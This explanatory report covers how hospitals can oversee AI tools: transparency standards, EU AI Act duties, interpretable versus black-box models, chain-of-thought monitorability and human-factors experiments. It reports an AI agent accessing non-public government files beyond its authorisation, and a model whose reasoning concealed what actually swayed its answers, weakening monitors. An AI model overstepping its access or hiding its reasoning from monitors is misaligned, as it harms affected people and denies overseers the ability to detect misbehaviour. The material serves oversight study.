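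Their alternative describes knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (learned from textbooks), instrumental (learned by using tools) or personal (gained from experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting. Needs range from long-term goals (such as trusting a model) through objectives (such as justifying a decision to a patient) to immediate tasks (such as judging whether one prediction is reliable). The same task can serve several objectives. For example, a radiologist judges a prediction's reliability to decide what to do with it, and a lawyer might do so to contest a decision based on it.

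This separation fits the four steps above, because an actor's needs determine what information she should get and her knowledge determines how it should be presented. It also includes people whom a list of job titles would miss. Suresh and colleagues point out that people with no training in machine learning may be the best placed to notice certain errors, because they know the setting and live with the consequences. The separation does create extra work, since the hospital has to find out what its radiologists know and cannot infer it from their job title.

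The engineering association IEEE wrote a transparency standard with levels that an assessor can test. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which covers five groups: end users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). The published version is IEEE 7001-2021. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment that applied the standard's rules for non-experts and bystanders, using fuller spoken information, gestures and signs.

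For a robot's end users, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive simulation. At level 3 the user can ask the robot why it just did something, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. A designer can provide any one of these without the others. The levels for accident investigators build on each other, starting with a recording of the robot's surroundings, then adding logs of its inputs and decisions, and then tools for visualising those logs. At the higher levels, certifiers may need source code and everything required to repeat the tests.

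A product complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues call a bare claim of compliance misleading and want a statement of the level for every group. They also recommend choosing the levels through an ethical risk assessment. In their example of a hospital cleaning robot, the fictional manufacturer writes down why it does not need certain higher levels. A hospital could do the same for its own lists, so that colleagues can challenge reasons such as "The radiologist does not get the training data because it would not change any decision she makes."

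The newest standard is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), published in November 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) is the European edition. The standard sorts information into four levels: the system's social and environmental context, the system as a whole, the models inside it, and the datasets. At the system level, it separates intended purposes from functional limitations and from uses the provider rules out. It gives buyers and vendors a shared vocabulary they can use in a contract, but it doesn't set a scale like IEEE's.

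These schemes disagree about who counts as an audience. Tomsett and colleagues include the system's creators, who need information to improve it. In the IEEE draft, designers, builders and operators apply the standard, and only the other groups benefit from it. ISO/IEC includes supply-chain partners and society at large. People whose data went into training have their own role in Tomsett's scheme but no group of their own in the IEEE draft. Chen has only three audiences (users, deployers and regulators), and Suresh and colleagues reject fixed groups.

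The disagreement matters for the clinical safety officer, who has the authority to suspend the CT tool. She is not its end user, an outside certifier or a lawyer, and she would count as an accident investigator only after something had gone wrong, so a hospital that relied on the IEEE draft alone might prepare nothing for her routine work. Chen's scheme groups her with the purchasing manager under the deployer, although the two need quite different facts. The schemes are more useful for identifying overlooked audiences than for deciding what to tell them.

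### An experiment on roles and trust

This sorting assumes that the same information affects people in different roles differently. Jantzen, Philipp and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Trust Me, I'm Transparent*, an online vignette study in which 335 participants read about a situation and rated it without working in it. The transparency interface offered global explanations, which describe how a system behaves in general rather than why it produced a particular output.

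Participants were either operators or end users, and each gave ratings at two points in time for two levels of risk. The interface raised perceived competence in every condition. Trust rose only among operators, and acceptance of the systems barely changed. Jantzen and colleagues estimated that the interface's effect came entirely through perceived competence among operators but only partly among end users.

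These findings show only the direction of each effect, and a statistically significant rise in trust can still be too small to change how anyone works. They are still evidence against giving every role the same interface and expecting the same response.

Researchers can learn much less about oversight from ratings of a described system, because raters do not have to catch a wrong output among hundreds of correct ones or overrule a machine while a patient waits. People can also report trust in a system and then ignore its advice, or report doubts and follow it anyway. More trust is not always better, since it can lead to overreliance. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to give overseers real outputs, some of them wrong, and count the errors they catch.

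Information can also be useful to end users, even though the result showed no effect for them. A patient may need to know that an AI tool contributed to her diagnosis so that she can ask for a second opinion, whether or not knowing this makes her trust the tool.

### What the provider must tell the deployer

The EU AI Act covers one part of this exchange of information in detail. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make its operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Some of the required content applies only where relevant or appropriate. The right-hand column is illustrative.

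| The instructions must cover | For the CT tool, this could mean |
|---|---|
| The provider's identity and contact details | An address for fault reports |
| The intended purpose | Flagging acute bleeds on adults' head scans |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could reduce them | The share of bleeds found in tests, and the drop on blurred scans |
| Known or foreseeable risks, including from foreseeable misuse | Staff may treat an unflagged scan as normal |
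| Performance for particular groups of people | Error rates for patients over 80 |
| Requirements for input data, and relevant facts about training and test data | The slice thickness that the tool expects |
| Help with interpreting and explaining outputs | What a probability of 80% means, and what a heatmap cannot show |
| Oversight measures under Article 14 | How to override a flag and stop the tool |
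| Changes that the provider planned in advance | A scheduled retraining and its expected effect |
| Computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance | How often to install updates |
| How to collect, store and interpret logs | Where the tool records each flag, and for how long |

It is hard for a document to be both complete and concise, and no single document can serve everyone in a hospital. Article 13 only covers getting the information to the deployer, so someone at the hospital still has to pick out the few lines the radiologist needs and pass the section on logs to the safety officer. Chen records a comparison with medicine that suggests what to leave out. Doctors prescribed aspirin for a long time without fully understanding how it worked, but patients needed to know the dose and the precautions.

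The instructions are also limited as evidence. An accuracy figure from the provider's tests describes how the system performed on the scanners and patients in those tests, so the safety officer has to check it against the hospital's own cases before she relies on it.

The provider may also depend on others for its facts. Barclay and Abramson (2021), in *Identifying Roles, Requirements and Responsibilities in Trustworthy AI Systems*, trace a chain from the practitioner who uses a system, through the integrator and the machine learning engineer, to the data scientist who collected the data. Each relies on the next for honest and sufficient information, and some may never have met. Barclay and Abramson start from a UNICEF recommendation that adults' data should not determine children's treatment. If whoever collected the CT scans did not record the patients' ages, the engineer cannot tell the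 integrator or the hospital how many of the patients were children. A buyer who needs that fact has to ask for it before signing the contract.

### What must travel back

The deployer learns things that the provider cannot see. A hospital learns the patient's confirmed diagnosis, while the provider knows at most that its tool flagged the scan. Without the confirmed diagnoses, the provider cannot count the bleeds its tool missed.

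Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the AI system according to the instructions for use and, where relevant, to tell the provider what they find. Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. After a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health, a deployer must immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 73 generally gives the provider up to 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it to the authorities, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases. Most incident reports for medical devices fall under medical-device law instead.

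The duty is strict about incidents and loose about everything less serious. Eight overrides on scanner 3 may harm nobody, because radiologists caught every one, and the hospital could reasonably doubt whether it has to report them. But they are the provider's best early sign that a scanner update has confused its tool. The hospital and provider can settle this in the contract, with three kinds of report:

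- **Errors.** Each month the hospital sends a sample of wrong outputs, with the confirmed diagnosis, the software version and the scanner settings.
- **Drift.** The hospital sends override and miss rates for each scanner, with the number of scans, and reports changes to its equipment or protocols in advance.
- **Incidents.** The hospital phones a contact at the provider the same day and sends the logs afterwards.

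The provider also has to report its findings to hospitals. If it traces the overrides to one scanner model, it needs to warn every hospital with that model and tell the hospital that reported the fault when it may switch the tool on again.

### Reasons to withhold information, and partial disclosure

Some actors have good reasons not to share everything. Barclay and Abramson consider complete transparency neither likely nor desirable, and argue that practitioners should instead be able to verify specific claims about a system. Tomsett and colleagues suggest giving different roles access to different kinds of explanation. Both proposals allow information to be shared in part, or only with some people, without being made fully public.

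Privacy limits what the provider and the hospital can share with each other. Some systems explain an output by showing similar cases from their training data, which could reveal another patient's scan to the radiologist. The provider could give her a heatmap instead, and let an auditor bound by confidentiality look at the training cases. When the hospital sends images to the provider, it can remove names and dates of birth and keep the scanner model and software version. That may not be enough for head scans, because software can sometimes reconstruct a recognisable face from them. The hospital can blur the face or let the provider analyse the images on the hospital's computers. Both take more effort, and removing too much can destroy the detail that explains the error.

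Companies also have trade secrets to protect, such as a model's design or a list of suppliers. Most overseers lose little if source code stays secret. Participants in Chen's roundtable thought full disclosure of code was infeasible and would mean little to users. A hospital cares about narrower claims. For example, a children's hospital might want to know whether at least a fifth of the training scans came from children. An independent assessor can inspect the dataset and confirm the answer without showing the hospital any scans. Similarly, the AI Act lets an authority obtain a high-risk system's source code by a reasoned request if it needs the code to assess conformity and other tests and documents have proved insufficient. The authority must keep the code confidential.

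The weakness of this arrangement is that the hospital has to trust the assessor, who can only answer the questions somebody asked. A provider might also call an embarrassing error rate a trade secret. The four steps help the hospital tell such a claim from a legitimate one. An error rate on blurred scans changes the radiologist's decisions, so the hospital should insist on seeing it. The hospital usually has no such reason to ask how the provider trained the model.

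Security is a stronger reason for delay. Winfield and colleagues note that secrecy is often a system's first line of defence. If a provider finds that someone could alter scans so that the tool misses bleeds, describing the weakness publicly before a repair is ready would help attackers. The provider can immediately tell the safety officer that the weakness exists and how to work around it, send the technical details to the hospital's security staff and the regulator, and publish them after the repair. Checking routine protections requires even less disclosure. In a medical example from the IEEE draft, a check confirms that the system encrypts patient data without requiring anyone to reveal an encryption key.

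People may also game a system once they understand it. Tomsett and colleagues mention a lender who fears that loan applicants will do this with a transparent scoring model. The lender could tell each applicant the main reasons for their own result and give an auditor the whole model. Applicants could still use those reasons to game the model to some extent, but without them they cannot challenge a mistake.

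### A report that arrived too late

In a 2026 case, nobody got the facts in time to act on them. In June, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, opened non-public files in a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least 72 days after the agent opened the files.

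There were two delays, which need different remedies. From June to August, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, so it had nothing to report. Better logs, alerts and someone to read them might have shortened this delay, but a reporting deadline would not have, because deadlines like the one in Article 73 run from the day a company becomes aware of an incident. The second delay lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. A deadline could have shortened it, though perhaps not by much, since OpenAI would have met a 15-day limit if it learned of the access on 26 August or later.

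The case also falls outside the exchange that Articles 13 and 26 set up between provider and deployer. An agent that works on the internet can affect an organisation that neither built it nor bought it. That organisation receives no instructions for use and may have no contact at the company. A report to a regulator may not reach it either.

Under the four steps, the portal's operator would be one of the people to inform. It has to decide whether to close the route the agent used, look for other visits, and warn anyone whose data was in the files. For each decision, it needs to know within hours or days which files the agent opened, when and how. OpenAI may have wanted to finish its investigation before saying more, and a company in that position can have sound security reasons to withhold technical details. But a short first notice with the portal's address, the time of access and a list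 of files would have let the government start checking its own records without revealing how the agent worked.

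## Choosing a system that can be overseen, and what that costs in performance

When a hospital chooses an AI system, it also decides much of what the system's overseers can know. If nobody can follow how a model arrives at its outputs, the screen can only show the radiologist an approximation of that process. A system that people can follow may be less accurate, as Chen noted, and may also be slower or cost more.

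The head-CT tool leaves little room for this choice, because deep neural networks do best on images and nobody can follow their calculations step by step. Suppose the hospital also wants to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge, so that nurses can phone them. The data is a table with a row for each patient and columns for age, diagnosis, blood results and earlier admissions. The hospital could buy an interpretable model, whose calculation a person can follow from inputs to output, or a black box, which is either too complicated to follow or kept secret by the vendor.

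### Why a readable model may be less accurate

A readable model has a simple form, and a simple form cannot fit every pattern. According to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), the generalised additive model is a particularly promising interpretable model for tables. It gives each column its own score and adds up the scores, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of columns:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

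If x₁ is age, a nurse can look at the curve f₁ and see how much being 80 adds to the predicted risk. Suppose a drug sends patients back to hospital, but only if they are over 75 and have weak kidneys. The model can include terms for the drug, age, weak kidneys and each pair of these, but not for all three together. It will therefore underestimate the risk for patients with all three or overestimate it for some patients with only one or two.

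*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) acknowledges that additive models perform worse on datasets where combinations of many variables dominate. Deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees can learn such combinations. Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, say that accuracy and transparency often conflict, but that this tendency varies with the domain and the resources available.

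### The case that the gap is often small

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for structured data whose columns are already meaningful. She argues that once an analyst has prepared such data properly, deep networks and boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

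One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The two models had similar rates of true and false positives. Rudin adds that long forms are more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

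Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine learning algorithm, so matching it does not show that three rules match the best model anyone could train. But she cites other studies in which interpretable and standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

A readable model can end up more accurate, because people who understand it can repair its data. Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text trouble tickets and accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, but the team improved its predictions significantly by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again. Its most accurate models were sparse, meaning they used few inputs.

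Rudin objects to the explanations a vendor might attach to its black box because they come from a second, simpler model, which must sometimes differ from the original. Otherwise, the hospital could use the simpler model instead. If the two models agree in 90% of cases, the second misdescribes the black box in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which those are. Heatmaps like the CT tool's leave out even more, since they show which parts of an image affected the network's output but not how the network used them. In one of Rudin's examples, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same picture of a dog look nearly the same.

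Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more work to build. CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the extra error the analyst will tolerate to remove one rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem, and someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable. Rudin thinks this effort costs less than a flawed model when the stakes are high, but she notes that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it.

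### What newer comparisons add

For tabular data, research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Rudin. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* reports that the explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model, performs competitively. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* reaches a similar conclusion about additive models, particularly for small datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off.

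Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, performed best at predicting a number, such as the length of a hospital stay. No method was reliably best at sorting cases into two groups, as in the readmission example. The size and shape of a dataset did not help predict which method would do best, so the hospital would have to try several on its own records. Because all 16 methods are interpretable, the ranking does not measure how far any of them falls behind a black box.

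In the same benchmark, models designed to stay small took significantly longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". This may be easy to accept for the readmission model, because the vendor spends the extra time when training the model, not each time a nurse looks up a patient.

Some models that researchers classify as interpretable are still hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that additive models with pair terms often learn such irregular shapes that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. Koike instead restricts every pair term to a simple, lopsided bell shape. On six tabular benchmarks, this model's accuracy was comparable to that of standard additive models and approached that of models with unrestricted pairs. Higher accuracy still required more components for a person to inspect. But sometimes several additive models predict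 about equally well even though their curves look very different, so the hospital can ask for the one its nurses find clearest.

The answer therefore depends largely on the data. Rudin's position is strong for the readmission model, which uses a table with meaningful columns. It is weaker if readmission depends on combinations of many columns. In that case the hospital should include boosted trees in the comparison, since they generally outperform deep networks on tables. Rudin grants that deep learning has a major performance advantage on images. She argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but three rules about pixels are unlikely to be enough to detect a bleed.

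### How 468 people chose

In an online experiment published in October 2025, Hunsicker and colleagues studied what people prefer when they have to choose between accuracy and transparency. They asked 468 participants to imagine choosing an AI system for an organisation. System A was right in 75% of cases and fully transparent, system B was right in 85% and partly transparent, and system C was right in 95% and not transparent at all.

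The researchers randomly varied three features of the task:

- Half the participants saw accuracy rates and the other half saw the equivalent error rates, such as 5% wrong in place of 95% correct.
- Half read that they alone were responsible and would have to justify their choice. The others read that their choice would only feed into the final decision.
- The system would assess the risk of an eye disease, screen job applicants, score borrowers, or select offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

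The average and spread of the choices imply that about a third of participants picked each system. Only the context of use had a reliable effect. The odds of preferring accuracy were about 1.9 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring, and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. Showing error rates did not significantly affect the choice. Accountability at first appeared to make the odds of preferring accuracy 1.45 times as high, but the effect was unstable when the researchers excluded participants who had failed a check on whether they noticed the instruction, so they decided not to interpret it. Together, the three features explained only about 4% of the variation in choices.

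People who tend to trust AI systems leaned towards accuracy, and people who enjoy exploring technology leaned towards transparency. The researchers measured these traits after the choice, so the choice may have influenced people's answers.

The wording did not change which system people chose, but participants who saw accuracy rates rated their system as more competent and trusted it more than those who saw error rates. A vendor could therefore make a buyer more confident by reporting accuracy rates instead of error rates, without improving the system.

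The participants were not professional buyers, and the whole questionnaire took them about seven minutes. Hunsicker and colleagues built the trade-off into the descriptions, so the experiment is not evidence that real systems differ by 20 percentage points. As in Jantzen and colleagues' vignette study, nobody used the systems, so the study measured only preferences. For transparency to outweigh a gap this large, overseers using system A would have to catch more than 20 of its 25 errors in a hundred, even if those using system C caught none of its five.

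### Language models that reason in text

Suppose the hospital wants a language model to draft radiology reports. Nobody can follow the model's internal calculations, but a person may be able to read its visible reasoning, also called a chain of thought. A second model can also monitor this reasoning and alert someone when it finds a problem. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two parts of monitorability, legibility, which is whether a human can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains everything a human would need to reach the same output. The leading models tested in October 2025 showed high monitorability.

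Reading a model's reasoning helps catch some errors more than others. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a monitor is most effective against harms that require complex reasoning, because the model probably has to write that reasoning out. It will miss harms that require none. If the drafting model compares four earlier scans and draws the wrong conclusion, the mistake may well be visible in its reasoning, but the reasoning may show no sign of a slip such as writing "left" for "right".

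Long reasoning also costs money and makes people wait, so developers train models to keep it short. This training could remove the parts of the reasoning that a monitor needs. The monitorability tax is the accuracy, speed or money that a developer or deployer gives up to keep a model's reasoning informative.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured how shorter reasoning affects three small open models. They used three training methods. The first cut off any response that exceeded a fixed length, the second put a target length in the prompt, and the third rewarded correct responses for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

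They first tested faithfulness, by checking whether the reasoning about one case helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case. The score is

(accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If observers predict 60% of answers without the reasoning and 72% with it, the reasoning closes 12 points of the 40-point gap to perfect prediction, for a score of 30%.

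Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model, method and target length. In Olmo3-7B, training with target lengths shortened the reasoning by around 70% and lowered the faithfulness score from 38.4% to around 21%. Keeping the original score would therefore mean paying for roughly three times as much reasoning. But in Qwen3-8B, the reward for relative brevity shortened the reasoning by 65%, and the score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. Paying for that model's longer reasoning would have brought no benefit on this measure.

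Most of the losses occurred because models became less consistent, not because text was missing. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After one version of the training, its reasoning still presented glucose in the prediabetic range as the main risk, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level. The faithfulness score on that task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. An overseer who read only one case would find nothing wrong with the reasoning.

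To test monitorability, Lewis-Lim et al. added a misleading hint to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. They checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning alone that the hint had changed the model's answer. A similar test used clues about what the user wanted to hear. The training mostly preserved monitorability, but could reduce it when it shortened the reasoning drastically. The drop depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's, not on its absolute length, so a buyer cannot judge monitorability just from how much a model writes.

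Choosing a model that is easier to monitor can also mean accepting lower accuracy. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that the link between capability and monitorability was weak and varied between models and tasks. Training one small model to follow instructions made its reasoning highly monitorable, but the model performed substantially worse.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

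The most prominent case so far is a much larger model, GPT-6 Astra. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares monitors given only the model's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or both. Monitors given only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and monitors given both generally did worse too. Monitors given only actions and outputs did better, although OpenAI attributes part of that gain to flaws in the tests.

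OpenAI traces most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed and was sometimes almost empty. When Astra reasoned for longer, the gap mostly closed. It remained in a test where patients expressed an opinion while asking health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed unrelated to it. This would matter to a hospital, because a doctor who reads such reasoning might mistake an answer influenced by the patient's opinion for an independent one.

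Part of the decline may be a side effect of better performance, because a model that can do a task without written reasoning has less need to produce any. Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions in OpenAI's tests. It also extended its monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". OpenAI is relying on fewer violations to make up for a lower chance of noticing each one, and it ran most of the supporting tests itself. If monitorability keeps declining at this rate, the company expects to become much less confident that its current monitoring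 can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has promised not to let monitorability decline past a limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour in training carries over to new situations.

Some experts worry more about Astra's successors. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts did not necessarily think this made Astra harder to monitor, but feared other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

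A hospital cannot change how a model was trained, but it can choose a model with more informative reasoning or pay for a setting that makes the model reason for longer. In OpenAI's tests, longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. Before buying, the hospital should also check that the vendor will let the hospital's staff or monitor see the reasoning.

### A rule for choosing

To choose between two systems, the hospital can estimate how many errors would get past its overseers with each one:

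errors that get through = errors the system makes − errors overseers catch + correct outputs overseers wrongly override

As with the two CT tools compared earlier, the less accurate system can still be the better choice. Leaving aside wrong overrides for now, the hospital should choose the transparent system if the extra errors overseers catch with it outnumber the errors the black box avoids.

Suppose a black-box model for predicting readmissions makes 50 errors per 1,000 patients and nurses catch 20% of them, so 40 go uncaught. The table compares this model with a transparent one under four sets of assumptions, using invented numbers throughout.

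| Assumption about the transparent model | Errors it makes | Errors nurses catch | Errors that get through | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly less accurate, and nurses catch half its errors | 70 | 35 | 35 | Transparent model |
| Slightly less accurate, but nurses are busy and catch 40% | 70 | 28 | 42 | Black box |
| Much less accurate, and nurses catch half its errors | 150 | 75 | 75 | Black box |
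| Equally accurate, and nurses catch 30% of its errors | 50 | 15 | 35 | Transparent model |

In the first row, the black box makes 20 fewer errors, but nurses catch 25 more with the transparent model, so the transparent model leaves 5 fewer uncaught. In the second row, the models are the same but nurses catch only 18 more with the transparent one, so the black box leaves 2 fewer uncaught. The better model for a well-staffed ward could therefore be the worse one for a ward where each nurse has twice as many patients.

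The hospital can also work out the catch rate at which the two systems are equally good. If the transparent model makes 70 errors, nurses must catch more than 43% of them (1 − 40/70) for it to be the better choice. If it makes 150, they must catch more than 73%. If nobody on the ward believes they could, the hospital can rule that model out without a trial. If the required rate is close to what nurses might manage, the hospital has to measure how many errors they actually catch with each system.

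Wrong overrides can also reverse the result. Suppose that, in the first row, nurses wrongly override two correct predictions from the black box and eight from the transparent model, because they can see reasons to disagree with the latter. The black box then leads to 42 errors and the transparent model to 43, so the black box is slightly better. The hospital should also weight errors by the harm they do, since failing to phone a patient who then collapses at home is worse than making an unnecessary call. For a language model, the hospital can use the monitor's catch rate in the same calculation and compare the errors prevented with the extra compute that longer reasoning requires.

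The vendor may know how many errors its black box makes, but it has little reason to find out how well a readable model would do. Rudin proposes that organisations that introduce black boxes should have to report the accuracy of interpretable methods too, and a hospital can demand this in its tender. For certain high-stakes decisions, she also considers a stricter rule that would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The fourth row of the table supports that rule, as long as being able to read the model doesn't make nurses worse at catching its errors or more likely to override it when it is right.

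## Why more information can make an overseer perform worse

In several experiments, people who saw more information about an AI system caught no more of its errors than people who saw less, and sometimes they caught fewer. A hospital that has bought a CT tool still has to decide how much to show the radiologist on duty. Her screen could show only the flag, or it could add a probability, a heatmap, last month's error rates and a paragraph of reasons, any of which might help her catch a wrong flag.

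### Reading takes time

If a radiologist reads 300 scans in a shift and spends ten seconds on each explanation, the explanations take up 50 minutes. She has to take that time from the scans or skip most of the explanations, in which case the hospital has gained little by showing them.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, warn that someone who receives too much information may take in only part of it, or none. But in the research they survey, some researchers found that explanations raised workload, some found that they lowered it by making critical information easier to get, and others found little change.

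More information could plausibly add to an overseer's workload or reduce it. A notice that the tool never received a scan takes a second to read and may save the radiologist a phone call to IT. The time it adds to her work is the reading time minus any time it saves her elsewhere, so the number of words on the screen is a poor guide to workload.

### Attention moves from the case to the explanation

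Details about a model can also distract people from the case they are judging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 online participants predicted the prices of New York apartments. Most participants had help from a simple statistical model.

The researchers randomly divided the first experiment's 1,250 participants into five groups. Two groups had a model that used two facts about each apartment, its floor area and number of bathrooms, and two had a model that used eight facts. Within each pair, one group could see how much each fact added to the price, while the other had a black box. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment, and the two models made the same predictions for all but one apartment, so the four groups with a model differed almost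 entirely in how it looked on the screen.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not account for how unusual this combination was, so its prediction was much too high. Participants who could see the model's workings, including the $350,000 figure, stayed closer to the bad prediction than participants with a black box. The same thing happened with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels.

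Participants who saw the workings of the two-fact model understood it well enough to be the best at guessing what it would predict. But on typical apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box followed theirs, even though following it would have made their predictions more accurate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the details kept people from noticing the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out unusual apartments almost eliminated the difference between clear and black-box models. This suggests that people had overlooked the oddity rather than noticed it and trusted the model anyway. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the workings of the eight-fact model had the most to read and made the worst price predictions. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers only thought of information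 overload after seeing the results.

The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, and a regression from 2018 is far simpler than current AI systems. The experiments are outdated as evidence about AI but still useful as evidence about human attention, which has not changed since. A radiologist studying which regions of an image influenced an AI system's flag could fail to notice that the patient moved during the scan.

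### An explanation can make a wrong output more convincing

A system can produce reasons for a wrong output as easily as for a right one. In clinical imaging, *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports that explanations improved people's performance when the explanation and the AI's output were both correct or both incorrect. Performance suffered when the AI was right but its explanation contained many mistakes, and correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong.

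An explanation can be correct even when the output it explains is wrong. Suppose the CT tool mistakes a harmless calcification for a bleed, and its heatmap highlights a bright spot that really is there. The radiologist checks the heatmap, finds it accurate, and may then believe the label as well.

In other experiments, explanations did no harm but did little to help people reject incorrect advice. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,403 students and personnel staff assessed job applicants and received correct or incorrect advice. Three of the experiments also varied whether heatmaps or charts explained the AI's advice. Incorrect advice led to worse decisions because people failed to reject it.

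Whether an explanation helps may depend on how difficult the decision is. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, gave 200 online participants tasks that ranged from easy to very hard. Explanations reduced overreliance on the easy tasks, where people could easily find the answer themselves. The benefit disappeared as the decisions got harder, and for the hardest ones the explanations may have increased overreliance. Explanations may therefore help the radiologist most with the flags she can easily check, where she needs the least help.

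Telling overseers about a system's weak spots can cause the opposite error. In *Be careful what you explain* (2023), Rieger and colleagues asked 128 online participants to estimate the percentage of bacteria in an image. An AI gave perfect recommendations for every colour of bacteria except one, for which it was wrong half the time. Participants who knew about the unreliable colour sensibly followed the AI more closely on the other colours. On the unreliable colour, they moved further from the AI's correct recommendations than uninformed participants did, but no further from its wrong ones.

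The warning made these participants suspicious without giving them a way to tell good recommendations from bad. A radiologist who knows the tool does badly on blurred scans may override some correct flags for the same reason. Such a warning is safer if she can judge a blurred scan herself or order a new one.

### People overestimate what they have understood

An overseer who believes she understands a tool may stop looking for its mistakes. In 2021 Chromik and colleagues showed non-technical users explanations of a model's individual predictions and asked them to work out how the model behaved in general. Forty people took part in supervised sessions and 107 online. They felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested their understanding.

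Checking an answer can also make people too sure of it. In one of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants read long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and then researched the claims online. Half also got guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its answers. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong, and the guidance brought no overall advantage.

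The participants knew that the model was usually right, and they had read its answer before looking for evidence, so they may have favoured evidence that supported it. In the other study, participants who read arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model was wrong, but again there was no advantage overall.

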